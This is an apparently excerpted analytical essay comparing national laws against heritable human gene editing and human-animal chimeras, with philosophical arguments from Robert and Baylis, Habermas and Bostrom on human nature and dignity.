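In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos his team had edited. The team had recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. It used CRISPR to try to disable CCR5, a gene whose protein helps HIV enter cells. People who inherit a broken copy of this gene from both parents strongly resist the most common forms of the virus. A third edited child was born in 2019.

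Doctors could already keep a father's infection from reaching his child by washing the sperm before fertilisation, so the editing was an attempt to protect healthy embryos from an infection they might catch later in life. The twins have new mutations in CCR5 that nobody had studied in people, rather than the natural variant.

On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. The crime was illegal medical practice under article 336 of China's Criminal Law, which punishes people who treat patients without a doctor's licence. According to the state news agency Xinhua, the court found that the three had no licences, had broken national rules on research and medicine, and had forged an ethics approval.

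Prosecutors used this offence because no crime covered the editing itself. Health ministry rules from 2003 barred clinics from manipulating the genes of embryos for reproduction, but breaking the rules was not a crime. The offence was a poor fit because a licensed fertility doctor, like our doctor in Lyon, could have implanted the same embryos without committing it. The longest sentence available was also three years unless the treatment had seriously damaged a patient's health or killed someone, and the parents, who were the patients, were unharmed.

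### China's new crime

Article 336-1 of China's Criminal Law, in force since 1 March 2021, punishes anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. It also covers some animal embryos. Licensed doctors can now be convicted too.

If the circumstances are "serious", the maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine. If they are "especially serious", it is three to seven years and a fine. The article defines neither term. A court would probably consider the number of embryos, whether a child was born, whether the child was injured and whether the parents were deceived. He Jiankui's case, which involved three births and forged documents, might well have counted as "especially serious". A single implantation that did not lead to a pregnancy might not even count as "serious", in which case it would not be a crime.

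The article mentions only embryos. A doctor who edited sperm and used it to fertilise an egg could argue that nobody had edited the embryo. The argument is weak if "gene-edited embryo" means any embryo with edited genes, but the wording does not rule it out.

China also changed its civil law. Technology Networks' *China Set to Tighten Regulations on the Application of Gene Editing* describes a draft civil code that listed human genes and embryos among personality rights, which protect things such as life and health. Lawyers expected the rule to make anyone who manipulates human genes responsible for what happens to the person. The final code kept the rule among personality rights, so a child injured by gene editing would have a good basis for claiming damages.

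An official 2024 ethics guideline is stricter in that it bans using edited eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction (quoted in Genetic Literacy Project, *‘Irresponsible’: China bans clinical research on germline human gene editing*, 2024). It is also more open, because it lets the authorities consider clinical research once scientists understand the risks and alternatives and there is broad social consensus. But Article 336-1 has no exception for approved research, so prosecutors could still charge a doctor who joined such a trial if they considered the authorised implantation "serious".

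### Japan's law of 2026

Japan's guidelines already opposed implanting edited embryos, but the Science Council of Japan warned that the law would not have punished the editing if the 2018 births had happened there. A government panel later recommended legislation. According to JST, the national science and technology agency, the panel reasoned that nobody could yet assess the risks properly and that unexpected genetic effects might pass to future generations.

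The Japanese ministries' notice of promulgation, 厚生労働省・こども家庭庁・文部科学省's *「ヒトゲノム編集胚等の取扱いの規制に関する法律」の公布について（通知）* (2026), includes the full statute. Article 3 forbids anyone to transfer an edited human embryo, egg or sperm into the womb of a woman or a female animal, except an animal in which a placenta cannot begin to form. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison, a fine of ¥10 million, or both. The offence has no threshold of seriousness, so a single transfer is a crime even if it fails.

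Japan's fine is about $63,000, according to Qazinform's *Japan to ban gene-edited embryos aimed at creating "designer babies"*, and is the same for a company as for a person. A French company would risk far more for cloning someone. A well-funded fertility business could easily pay Japan's fine, so the real deterrent is the prison sentence for its staff.

Scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory, but they must first send the government a plan and wait sixty days, during which ministers can order them to change or abandon it. Anyone who edits embryos without filing a plan, or files a false one, risks a year in prison. The law also covers embryos made from laboratory-grown eggs and sperm, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Researchers are trying to make these eggs and sperm from stem cells, which could one day give clinics far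 more eggs to edit.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, attached a resolution to the bill, and the health ministry (厚生労働省) reprints extracts in its summary, *ヒトゲノム編集胚等の取扱いの規制に関する法律（令和８年７月17日成立）の概要* (2026). Members worried that doctors might carry out transfers in secret, and asked the government to set up a channel for reporting such transfers. They also asked it to keep studying clinical use and to consult people with hereditary diseases or disabilities, and their families, as it does so. The statute itself requires a general review within five years of coming into force.

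### Older and newer bans compared

| State and law | Forbidden act | Maximum penalty | Place in the law | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China:** Criminal Law, article 336-1 (2021) | Implanting an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or animal, in serious circumstances | 7 years and a fine | Public order chapter, among public health crimes | None in the article |
| **Japan:** Act No. 70 of 2026 | Transferring an edited embryo, egg or sperm into a woman or animal | 10 years, ¥10 million, or both | Separate statute on edited embryos | Safety of human life and body |
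| **United Kingdom:** Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, amended 2008 | Placing in a woman an embryo, egg or sperm with altered DNA | 10 years, a fine, or both | Statute that licenses fertility clinics and embryo research | None in the act |
| **Canada:** Assisted Human Reproduction Act (2004) | Knowingly altering a human cell or embryo so that descendants can inherit the change | 10 years, C$500,000, or both | Statute on assisted reproduction | Several principles, including children's health and "the integrity of the human genome" |
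| **Germany:** Embryo Protection Act (1990) | Altering the genes of a human germline cell, or fertilising with an altered egg or sperm | 5 years or a fine | Separate criminal statute | Injury to children from failed experiments, in the government's memorandum |
| **Australia:** Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002 | Altering a human cell's genome with the intention that descendants inherit the change | 15 years | Statute against cloning and other uses of embryos | Concerns, "including ethical concerns", about reproductive science |
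| **United States:** budget rider, since 2015 | None; the regulator may not consider applications for trials | None specific to editing | Annual budget law | None in the rider |

France is missing from the table because its crimes against the human species do not include heritable editing.

The British, Chinese and Japanese laws punish doctors who put an edited embryo in a womb. In Germany, Canada and Australia, the alteration itself can be a crime. This difference matters most to researchers. A scientist in Britain can edit embryos under a licence, but the same experiment in Canada might lead to ten years in prison, because the Canadian offence applies even if no one starts a pregnancy.

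If engineers built an artificial womb, article 3 of Japan's statute would not apply to it, because the statute defines a womb as the internal reproductive organs of a woman or a female animal. Canada's ban would apply, as would the draft treaty by Annas and his colleagues.

### What does each law protect?

Japan's law protects the people who might be born from edited embryos. Its purpose clause states that editing may cause unpredictable changes, which could seriously affect a child's development and, over generations, individuals and society. The law's stated aims are the safety of human life and body and the sound development of science.

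Japan's cloning law of 2000, *ヒトに関するクローン技術等の規制に関する法律* (on the website of the Cabinet Office, 内閣府), also names human dignity and social order among its reasons. For the 2026 law, dignity appears only in the Diet's resolution, which does not bind the courts. The omission was probably deliberate, because the new law refers to the cloning act and legislators therefore knew the older wording.

The range of techniques in the law is evidence against reading its reference to future generations as concern for the species. In the planning paper *「法的規制」の具体的内容（案）*, from the health ministry (厚生労働省), the ban would cover epigenome editing, which changes how active a gene is without rewriting it, and even the editing of RNA, the short-lived copies that cells make of their genes. An RNA edit would usually leave the human gene pool unchanged, but it could still injure the child.

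Germany's reason is similar. In a 1989 memorandum, the government argued that nobody could develop germline therapy without experiments on human beings, and that failures would leave children with severe and irreversible injuries. It did not rely on a duty to keep the genome unchanged.

China put the crime in its criminal law's chapter on public order, beside illegal medical practice and offences against the control of infectious diseases, which suggests that legislators mainly wanted to protect the state's control of medicine. That fits the He Jiankui case, in which a scientist had evaded the rules and embarrassed the government. The placement also helps to explain why the crime covers only serious cases, since a minor breach of public order may deserve only an administrative penalty. The civil code protects the child separately.

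The British act gives no reason for its ban. But Parliament accepted some inherited changes when it legalised mitochondrial replacement, and in 2022 Australia passed a law to permit the procedure. These exceptions would be hard to defend if either country's law protected the genome for its own sake.

Canada comes closest to protecting the species. Its act opens with a list of principles, one of which is that "human individuality and diversity, and the integrity of the human genome ..." But the children's health and well-being come first on that list, and the principles guide the interpretation of the act without creating offences.

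If editing became perfectly safe and predictable, the reasons behind the Japanese and German bans would mostly disappear, and Japan's five-year review would be a natural time to relax the law. The Canadian principle and the French Civil Code would still count against editing. Most of these statutes therefore protect people from a dangerous procedure, and only a few would give a prosecutor any argument against a change to the species that hurt nobody.

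### The American budget rider

Making a gene-edited baby is not a federal crime in the United States. Instead, Congress controls how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, may spend its money.

The FDA treats an edited embryo as a biological product, so a company must apply before testing one in people. Normally the trial can begin thirty days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. In December 2015 Congress added a rider to the budget that forbids the FDA to spend money on acknowledging any application for research that involves creating or modifying an embryo to include a heritable genetic change. The rider also deems such an application not received, so the thirty days never start and the trial cannot lawfully begin.

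A doctor who went ahead anyway could face prosecution for distributing an unapproved product. The general maximum is one year in prison for a first offence, or three if the offender intended to deceive. These penalties are much lower than in Canada or Britain, and the doctor's offence would be breaking the rules on medicines.

Congress has to renew the rider with each budget. If it lapsed, the FDA would have to consider applications for editing, though it could still reject them on safety grounds. The rider also prevents the FDA from advising companies on what evidence of safety it would want, which even people who oppose gene-edited babies may find unhelpful.

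### How many states prohibit it?

The usual count is about 70 countries. Hunt refers to "the law in 70 countries", but that count probably includes many rules that are not laws.

Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky and colleagues surveyed 106 countries for a 2020 paper in *The CRISPR Journal* and found relevant policies in 96. Seventy-five countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions. No country expressly permitted the practice.

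The researchers counted statutes, regulations, guidelines and treaties together, so a guideline with no penalty counts as much as Australia's fifteen-year prison term. A state could be listed because it had ratified the Oviedo Convention, even if its own law set no punishment. The count is a sensible measure of how widely governments disapprove of gene-edited babies, but a poor guide to where a doctor would go to prison. Nobody seems to have published a reliable worldwide count of criminal bans alone.

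### South Africa's disputed ban

South Africa is hard to classify. In 2024 its National Health Research Ethics Council issued guidelines that set conditions for research on heritable editing. Critics took this to mean that South Africa had become the first country to permit heritable editing. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*, a study of the episode, calls it a "short-lived experiment".

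A guideline cannot permit what a statute forbids, so the legal dispute is about section 57(1) of the National Health Act. The section forbids anyone to "manipulate any genetic material", including that of human gametes and embryos, or engage in any activity, such as nuclear transfer, "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". If the words about cloning apply to both prohibitions, the section bans only cloning. If they apply only to the second, any manipulation of human genetic material is a crime. This second reading cannot be right, because it would make gene therapy for ordinary patients a crime.

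But the act defines reproductive cloning as manipulating genetic material "in order to achieve the reproduction of a human being". Read literally, this covers editing an embryo and implanting it, although people don't normally call that cloning. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, so a defendant could ask the court to interpret the section narrowly and give "cloning" its ordinary meaning.

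Both readings are reasonable. The definition favours a ban, since legislators who meant only copying could easily have written that. On the other hand, it is unfair to imprison doctors for cloning if they have not cloned anyone. Until a court decides or parliament amends the act, South Africa should not be counted either as a state that has made gene-edited babies a crime or as one that has not.

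### Has editing become safer?

Both embryo studies that Hunt describes used base editing. The older form of CRISPR has sometimes caused large unintended changes in human embryos, perhaps even the loss of a whole chromosome.

Kathy Niakan's team at the University of Cambridge used base editing on embryos that fertility patients had donated to study what a gene called NANOG does. They found that the gene plays a key part in establishing the first cells of the future fetus and placenta. *Nature* published the study on 25 June 2026. The work was basic biology and might help explain why so many embryos fail during fertility treatment.

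Dietrich Egli's team at Columbia University came closer to something a clinic might offer. They introduced one of two mutations into newly fertilised eggs, either in PCSK9, which affects cholesterol, or in HBG, a gene for the form of haemoglobin that a fetus uses to carry oxygen. Egli chose these mutations because scientists had already studied both closely for treating ordinary patients. A journal conditionally accepted his paper in July.

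Both teams concluded that base editing made chromosome damage less likely. But both also found unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA, and embryos in which only some cells had the intended edit. This second problem, called mosaicism, is especially difficult for clinics because doctors usually test an embryo by removing a few cells, which may not match the rest. Egli says scientists have taken only the first few steps in a long process.

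Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, points out that nobody can test a pregnancy without an actual pregnancy and a child. However much the technology improves, the first edited children will therefore be part of an experiment, which is what the German government feared in 1989. This is a good reason to demand very strong evidence first, but not quite a reason for a permanent ban, since the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation was an experiment in the same sense.

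Zoloth also doubts the value of edits like the one in PCSK9, because people can already lower their risk of heart disease through medicine and lifestyle. A ban with exceptions only for fatal childhood diseases would not allow this edit, but one with exceptions for "prevention" might.

### Companies that want the bans to change

Some investors are betting that the rules will change. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) profiles Origin Genomics, a New York start-up whose founder and chief executive is Cathy Tie. The company is testing ways to repair defective genes in cells and hopes to show that the benefits of using its technology on embryos outweigh the risks.

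Preventive, a company in San Francisco, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing can be safe. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive promised to publish its results and not to try for a pregnancy until the research justified it.

Neither company breaks American law by doing laboratory work with private money. Their research could help governments, which now have little evidence on safety. But a company with impatient investors is badly placed to decide that its own product should never reach the market.

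In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They cited safety and ethics, but they also have a commercial interest. Together they represent many of the companies and scientists who develop somatic treatments, which affect only the patient, and a scandal over an edited baby could frighten the public away from those treatments.

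The moratorium would bind nobody unless governments adopted it, and most countries in the table already have a stronger rule. It would make the most difference in countries with no rule. Its fixed ten-year term may also lead people to think editing should begin when the term ends, even if scientists have not solved the safety problems.

### Going abroad

In *Nature Medicine* in September 2026, Tsutomu Sawai, an ethicist at Hiroshima University, called Japan's law an important step but warned that people may travel to countries with weaker rules. UA.News' *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing* reports that he wants governments to coordinate their policies. He also accepts that new safety data or changes in ethical thinking could justify revising the ban.

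In 2016 a team led by John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, announced that a Jordanian couple had had a boy through mitochondrial replacement. The team prepared the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, which had no specific law against the procedure. In 2017, when the boy was more than a year old, the FDA wrote to Zhang to tell him to stop marketing the technique.

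Companies may also take gene editing to countries that allow it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked for places that might allow its work, including the United Arab Emirates.

National laws differ in whether they cover acts committed abroad. China's Criminal Law generally applies to Chinese citizens abroad, although prosecutors may drop a case if the maximum sentence is three years or less, as it is for the less serious form of the embryo offence. Japan's criminal law normally applies only to acts in Japan unless a statute extends it, and the penalty articles of the 2026 act do not. So a Japanese doctor who implanted an edited embryo in a country without a ban would probably not commit the new crime.

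The Japanese law also lets researchers export an edited embryo without filing a plan first, as long as they report the export promptly afterwards. The ministries could still forbid exports for reproduction through the official guidelines on handling edited embryos, which the act requires researchers to follow.

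## How does the law guard the boundary between humans and animals?

Germany, Canada and France all forbid adding animal cells to a human embryo, but none of them forbids adding human stem cells to a pig embryo, even though the result may contain far more living human tissue. Under most of these laws, whether an experiment is legal depends on which embryo the scientist starts with.

### Five ways of mixing

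Joining human and animal gametes can produce a hybrid. Fertility doctors used to do a version of this to test whether a man's sperm could enter hamster eggs. Adding animal cells to a human embryo produces a chimera. So does adding human cells to an animal embryo, which researchers do in the hope of growing organs for transplant. The cells of a human embryo in an animal's womb would stay human, so the embryo would not be a mixture. A surgeon can also give a patient an animal's organ.

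Transplants have gone furthest in practice, and the embryo laws do not cover them. Surgeons routinely use pig, cattle and horse tissue, according to *L'évolution de l'Homme* (Legros, 2020). The heart valves they use no longer contain living cells. But in January 2022, surgeons at the University of Maryland gave a dying man a living heart from a pig with six added human genes. Science News' *Surgeons transplanted a pig's liver into a human* (2025) describes a gene-edited pig liver that produced bile in a brain-dead patient. BioWorld's *Xenotransplantation* describes a pig lung that worked for nine days in another brain-dead patient.

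A patient with a living pig organ has cells from two species. Boisseau-Sowinski (2010), in *A la recherche d'une distinction juridique de l'homme et de l'animal*, writes that such a patient is without doubt still a person in French law. National laws differ on the other four acts, which involve gametes or embryos.

| | Germany | Canada | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joining human and animal gametes** | Crime if the embryo can develop | Crime if the purpose is reproduction | Legal with a licence | No express rule |
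| **Adding animal cells to a human embryo** | Crime if the cells can develop with it | Crime | Legal with a licence | Forbidden |
| **Adding human stem cells to an animal embryo** | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if animal DNA does not predominate | Legal; scientists must declare it if they plan a pregnancy |
| **Placing a human embryo in an animal** | Crime | Crime to use the embryo to create a human being | Forbidden | Forbidden for research embryos |

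### Germany and Canada

Germany's *Act for the Protection of Embryos* (1990) sets a maximum of five years in prison for these offences. Section 7 applies to anyone who "undertakes" the forbidden act. Under German criminal law, that includes attempting it, so even a failed experiment can be a crime.

The section also makes it a crime to merge two human embryos or to add another person's stem cells to a human embryo, even though the result would be entirely human. Twin embryos occasionally fuse naturally in the womb.

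Section 7 does not cover some procedures that do involve animals. In 2008 the German Ethics Council heard about British experiments in which scientists put a human cell nucleus into an animal egg. Reich (2008) explained in *Genetische Chimärenbildung* that section 7 would not apply, because neither an egg nor a nucleus is an embryo and no fertilisation takes place. Section 7 also does not cover putting human stem cells into a pig embryo, because the act counts a cell as an embryo only if it could develop into an individual, which these stem cells cannot do. It does not stop a doctor from placing an ordinary pig embryo in a woman either. Parliament has had little occasion to close these gaps, since it changed the act only once in thirty years, as Röttger (2022) notes in *Transgene Tiere*.

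Canada's law is clearer but has a similar gap. The *Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2004) defines an embryo as "a human organism" in its first 56 days. A chimera is an embryo with a cell from a non-human life form, or one made of cells from several humans. Creating a chimera is a crime even if it never leaves the laboratory. A pig embryo with human cells is not a chimera under the act unless it has so many human cells that a court would call it a human organism, and the act gives no test for that.

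Canadian law is looser than German law in that it forbids creating hybrids only if this is done "for the purpose of reproduction", so a laboratory could join human and animal gametes for research. But its definition of a hybrid expressly includes an animal egg with a human nucleus, which German law does not cover.

### The British licence

Britain lets scientists create most kinds of human-animal embryo under licence, but bans anyone from placing one in a woman or an animal. Parliament added section 4A to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* in 2008, and it took effect in 2009. It created a category called the "human admixed embryo", which includes hybrids, human embryos with animal cells or animal DNA, and animal eggs with a human nucleus. Scientists may not keep such an embryo for more than fourteen days, or after the primitive streak (the first sign of the body's axis) appears,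 if that happens sooner.

Researchers wanted to use animal eggs to make stem cells because human eggs were scarce. Boisseau-Sowinski describes an embryo that a Newcastle team made in 2008 from a cow's egg and human cells. It lived for three days and reached 32 cells. Much of the demand for animal eggs disappeared when scientists learned to make similar stem cells from skin.

The category ends with a catch-all for any other embryo that contains both human and animal DNA "but in which the animal DNA is not predominant". A pig embryo with a few human cells therefore falls, sensibly, under the rules on animal experiments, but the act does not explain how to measure predominance. A scientist could count cells across the whole embryo, or give more weight to the brain. The balance could also shift as the embryo grows, and an experiment that began lawfully under the animal rules would then need a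 licence it doesn't have.

### What France changed in 2021

In 2011 France banned the creation of "transgenic or chimeric" embryos. Legros (2022) points out in *Las quimeras y el derecho francés* that Parliament did not define these words or set a penalty. French scientists went on adding human stem cells to rabbit and monkey embryos, which they grew for no more than three days and never transferred to a female. They evidently took the ban to cover only human embryos.

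The bioethics law of 2021 replaced the ban with a narrower one on adding cells from other species to a human embryo. It also expressly provided for inserting human stem cells into an animal embryo and transferring that embryo to a female animal. The Senate had deleted the article that narrowed the ban, but the National Assembly restored it.

Scientists must declare such a project to the Agence de la biomédecine, the public body that oversees embryo research. According to French Business Law's *Article L2151-7 of the French Public Health Code*, the agency's director must oppose any project that conflicts with articles 16 to 16-8 of the Civil Code. These include article 16-4, so the director could in theory stop an experiment on pigs to protect the integrity of the human species. Legros writes that the work may begin if the agency does not object within four months. The law sets no maximum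 for the length of the animal's pregnancy or the share of human cells.

Legros thinks Parliament dropped the word "chimera" to make the practice more acceptable. Parliament put the remaining ban in the Public Health Code, but she thinks its symbolic importance called for the Civil Code. Breaking the rules on stem-cell research can lead to seven years in prison and a €100,000 fine, and she regrets that the penalty is no higher when an animal is involved.

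More than sixty deputies challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which rejected their case in its *Décision n° 2021-821 DC du 29 juillet 2021* (2021). They objected that the new sentence dropped the word "transgenic" and so let scientists add foreign DNA to human embryos, which they called an attack on the genetic heritage of the species. They also objected that it mentioned only human embryos and so implicitly allowed human cells in animal embryos, which they thought would damage the distinction between humans and animals.

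On the first objection, the Council held that the safeguards were sufficient. The agency must authorise each project, and scientists may use only embryos left over from fertility treatment. The fourteen-day limit and the ban on starting a pregnancy also apply.

The Council avoided the second objection. It held that the disputed sentence concerned only human embryos and was not meant to change the rules on animal embryos, which are in other articles of the law. The deputies had not challenged those provisions, and the Council chose not to examine them on its own initiative. The abstract of *Conseil Constitutionnel (2021-821 DC, 29 JULY 2021). Recherches sur l'embryon, droit, éthique*, a legal commentary, describes the decision as upholding a right to create "transgenic or chimeric embryos". That is true of transgenic embryos, but the Council has never decided whether putting human cells in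 an animal embryo respects human dignity.

Under current French rules, our doctor in Lyon could, with permission, insert a pig gene into a human embryo for research, because exogenous DNA can come from an animal. The doctor could not add even one pig cell. This is strange because only the gene would become part of the embryo's own genome, which a child born from the embryo could pass on.

### Japan and the American states

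Japan also distinguishes between human and animal embryos. Its cloning law of 2000 makes it a crime to transfer a human embryo containing animal cells to any womb. For animal embryos containing human cells, official guidelines used to require scientists to destroy them within fourteen days and ban their transfer to a womb. The science ministry removed both limits in March 2019, so researchers with approval can now bring such animals to birth.

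That July a government committee approved the first project, in which the stem-cell biologist Hiromitsu Nakauchi planned to grow human pancreas tissue in rodents. His team reportedly agreed to stop if human cells made up more than 30 per cent of an animal's brain.

The United States has no federal ban. Since 2015 the National Institutes of Health has declined to fund research that puts human stem cells into very early animal embryos, but private funders can still pay for it. Louisiana in 2009 and Arizona in 2010 made it a crime to create certain "human-animal hybrids". Arizona's definition includes a human embryo with enough non-human material to make it uncertain whether the embryo belongs to Homo sapiens, and an animal whose brain is wholly or mostly human neural tissue. Unusually, the brain clause applies to the resulting animal, however scientists made it.

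### How far the experiments have gone

In April 2021 a team led by Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte and Weizhi Ji reported injecting monkey embryos with 25 human stem cells each, six days after fertilisation. A day later the team found human cells in 132 embryos. Of these, 103 were still developing on day 10, but only three were alive on day 19, when the experiment ended. The team never put any of the embryos in a womb. Day 19 is past the limit for growing human embryos in Britain and France, but that limit would not have applied to monkey embryos.

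In 2023 scientists at the Guangzhou Institutes of Biomedicine and Health grew early kidneys partly from human cells inside pigs. They disabled two genes that pig embryos need to make kidneys, so that human cells could form them instead. They transferred 1,820 embryos to 13 sows and ended the pregnancies within 28 days. In the five embryos they analysed, human cells made up 50 to 60 per cent of the early kidney. They found very few human cells in the brain and spinal cord, and none in the tissue that becomes the ovaries or testes.

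Lai Liangxue, one of the leaders of that project, presented similar work on hearts in June 2025. Human Progress' *Tiny human hearts grown in pig embryos for the first time*, which quotes a report from *Nature*, explains that his team disabled two heart genes in pig embryos and added a handful of human stem cells when each embryo had about a dozen cells. The embryos lived for up to 21 days and grew beating hearts the size of a fingertip. Lai thought the human cells might have disrupted the hearts' function.

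News reports exaggerated the result. The Star's *Human heart structure beats 21 days in pig embryo in Chinese chimera study* (2025) reports that the heart beat for 21 days, but the whole embryo lived only that long and had to form a heart first. EARA's *Human hearts grow successfully in pig embryos* describes the study as unpublished. According to BioNews' *Mice, pigs and humans*, scientists at the same conference presented mice with human cells in specific organs.

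This research is not close to producing an organ for a patient, but it undermines one reason for the law to leave animal embryos alone. In 2018 the Agence de la biomédecine noted that human cells generally made up less than one per cent of these embryos. France's ethics committee concluded that the embryo remained an animal. A pig with a half-human kidney can still fairly be called an animal, but the share of human cells is no longer negligible in the organ researchers want to grow.

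In Le Quotidien du Médecin, the stem-cell researcher Pierre Savatier objects that a legal maximum on the share of human cells in a chimera would be useless, because nobody can know the share until the chimera exists. This is a good argument against making the share a condition for starting, but the Japanese project shows that scientists can agree to stop if they find too many human cells.

### Robert and Baylis on moral confusion

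The best-known philosophical paper on this subject is *Crossing Species Boundaries* (2003), by Jason Scott Robert and Françoise Baylis. Baylis later defended the Oviedo Convention's ban on heritable editing.

Their argument begins with the dispute over what a species is, which Bioy also cites. No single definition, whether based on interbreeding, ancestry or shared traits, works for every organism, and no set of genes is found in every human and in no other animal. If species have no fixed boundaries, mixing them cannot be wrong simply because it crosses a natural barrier.

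They then reject several common objections. They argue that disgust is a poor guide because people have felt it towards many harmless things, and that calling chimeras unnatural is a weak objection because much of medicine is unnatural too.

Yet Robert and Baylis think people have a reason to resist creating beings that are partly human. In everyday life we treat the boundary between humans and animals as fixed. We eat pigs, own them and experiment on them, but we don't treat people this way. A partly human being would force us to decide which treatment it deserved, and our decision could unsettle how we treat other animals and perhaps some humans. Robert and Baylis call this "moral confusion" and consider it the most plausible explanation of the resistance. They do not claim to have proved that creating such beings is wrong.

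The biological part of the argument is convincing but, like Bioy's argument, it doesn't cast doubt on the clear cases. The argument from confusion is weaker. Interracial marriages once confused societies that sorted everyone by race, but the sorting was at fault. Someone who thinks we treat pigs badly might even welcome a being that made us reconsider.

### Dignity, minds and bright lines

Some critics think dignity explains better than confusion why mixing humans and animals can be wrong. In *Developing Human-Nonhuman Chimeras in Human Stem Cell Research* (2005), Phillip Karpowicz, Cynthia Cohen and Derek van der Kooy connect dignity with capacities such as reasoning and free choice. They argue that giving an animal some of these capacities in a body that could not exercise them would be an affront to dignity. Their view would permit a human kidney in a pig and would focus the law on the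 brain.

Gaining such capacities would not obviously harm the animal, though. Robert Streiffer argued in *At the Edge of Humanity* (2005) that the danger lies in how the animal would be treated afterward. If it acquired the moral status of a person, scientists would probably still treat it as a laboratory animal, which would be a terrible wrong. This could easily happen because nobody would know in advance what to look for and the laboratory would own the animal.

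The most serious reason for caution is that human cells might change how an animal thinks, and there is a little evidence that they can. In 2013 a team led by Steven Goldman at the University of Rochester transplanted human glial cells, which support neurons, into the brains of newborn mice. As adults, these mice learned faster than mice given mouse cells. They were still very far from having human minds, but a monkey's brain is larger and more like ours.

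Embryo laws are badly designed for this risk. Goldman's mice were already born, so neither the German, Canadian and British rules on mixed embryos nor the French declaration would have applied to them. Arizona's clause does cover the brain, but "mostly human" may be a very late point at which to set the limit.

A simple ban is practical because scientists and police can easily tell whether someone has added an animal cell to a human embryo, but may never agree on whether a monkey is self-aware. If the worst outcome is terrible and hard to recognise, it makes sense to ban experiments well before they could reach it. But the existing ban covers the wrong experiments. It forbids a German scientist to add a mouse cell to a human embryo for three days in a dish, which could not produce a mind of any kind, but does not forbid human cells in a monkey embryo that develops to birth. A ban on bringing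 such monkeys to term would be just as clear and would target the worst outcome much more directly.

### A gene pool or a legal order?

These laws do little to protect the human gene pool. A mixed being could affect it only if it were born, produced human eggs or sperm, and had a child with a human. British law prevents this by keeping mixed embryos out of the womb. Bans on making them in the laboratory add nothing to that protection. The French rule permits a pig gene but not a pig cell, even though the gene poses the greater genetic risk.

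Germany and Canada punish people for combining two human embryos, so their laws must partly protect the human embryo itself, or the individuality of the child it might become.

The rest makes most sense as a defence of the legal division between persons and things. Arizona punishes anyone who creates an embryo whose species is uncertain, and that uncertainty is almost exactly the confusion that Robert and Baylis described. The American patent office has defended the same division. Boisseau-Sowinski writes that in 2005 it refused a patent on a human–ape mixture as too close to a human being. She believes a scientist had created this being, but the applicant, the biologist Stuart Newman, had only described it. He wanted to provoke a debate and keep others from owning one.

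The legal division between persons and things deserves protection, because people can own and kill things but not persons. Legislators can protect it by banning human-animal mixtures, but they could also decide in advance how to treat a being that falls between the categories. None of these embryo laws does so, and Boisseau-Sowinski reports that French legal scholars already disagree about whether such a being would be a person.

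## Is there a good argument for preserving human nature by law?

There is probably no good argument for using law to keep people's typical traits and capacities as they are. Philosophers' arguments for preserving human nature are mostly about other concerns, such as equality or a child's freedom, and they support narrower laws than a ban on changing the species.

Many worries about genetic enhancement concern particular people, such as children whose parents expect too much of them. Kornienko (2025) points out in *Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature* that other critics think enhancement would disrupt humanity as a whole or even endanger the species. A law to protect the species is justified only if one of these larger claims is true.

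### Habermas on being the author of one's life

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas is best known for the view that a moral rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in free discussion. Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, asks what would happen to morality if parents could choose their children's traits. His target is "liberal eugenics", in which parents buy improvements on a market and the state stays neutral. His argument runs roughly like this:

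1. In a morality of equals, each person must be able to see herself as the sole author of her life and as everyone else's equal by birth.
2. A person whose parents chose her traits to suit their own preferences may be unable to see herself in these ways.
3. If designing children became normal, people could lose the self-understanding that this morality needs.
4. We have good reason to want to go on living by this morality.
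5. So the law should stop parents from designing their children, except to prevent evils that anyone would want to avoid.

Suppose parents have an embryo edited for musical talent, and their daughter wants to be an athlete. If they had only pushed her to practise, she could argue with them and later reject what they wanted. She can still refuse to play music, but Habermas thinks she cannot contest an intention her parents carried out by editing her genes. She can also never change places with them, because a child cannot choose her parents' genes.

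The fourth premise is unusual because it rests on species ethics, a judgement about what kind of beings we want to be. Habermas relies on this judgement because he accepts that moral rules cannot prove that we should keep morality itself. He expects reasonable people to go on disagreeing about it. *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, notes his concession that no single argument settles the matter.

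Defenders of liberal eugenics reply that upbringing also shapes us without our consent. A child who starts tennis at four may be an adult before she can object, too late to get her childhood back. Habermas answers that upbringing works mostly through language and reasons, which people can later reconsider. Where early training is irreversible, he thinks the parents deserve the same criticism, so their behaviour doesn't justify genetic design.

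That is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it weakens the case for criminal law. States do not imprison parents for making a child practise tennis. If genetic design is wrong for the same reason, it might deserve disapproval or regulation, but it is hard to see why it deserves prison.

Some critics think the argument exaggerates what genes do. Metapsychology's *The Future of Human Nature*, another review, objects that a genome is not a program but one of many resources that shape an organism. Habermas had anticipated this objection, and he thinks the damage would occur in the daughter's mind when she learned of the design, however little the edit determined.

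The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading defender of human enhancement, replies that she would be mistaken. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) argues that she has as much choice as she would have had with genes selected by chance, and perhaps more if the edit widened her abilities. Bostrom adds that people in the 1970s predicted severe psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation, and that the damage never appeared.

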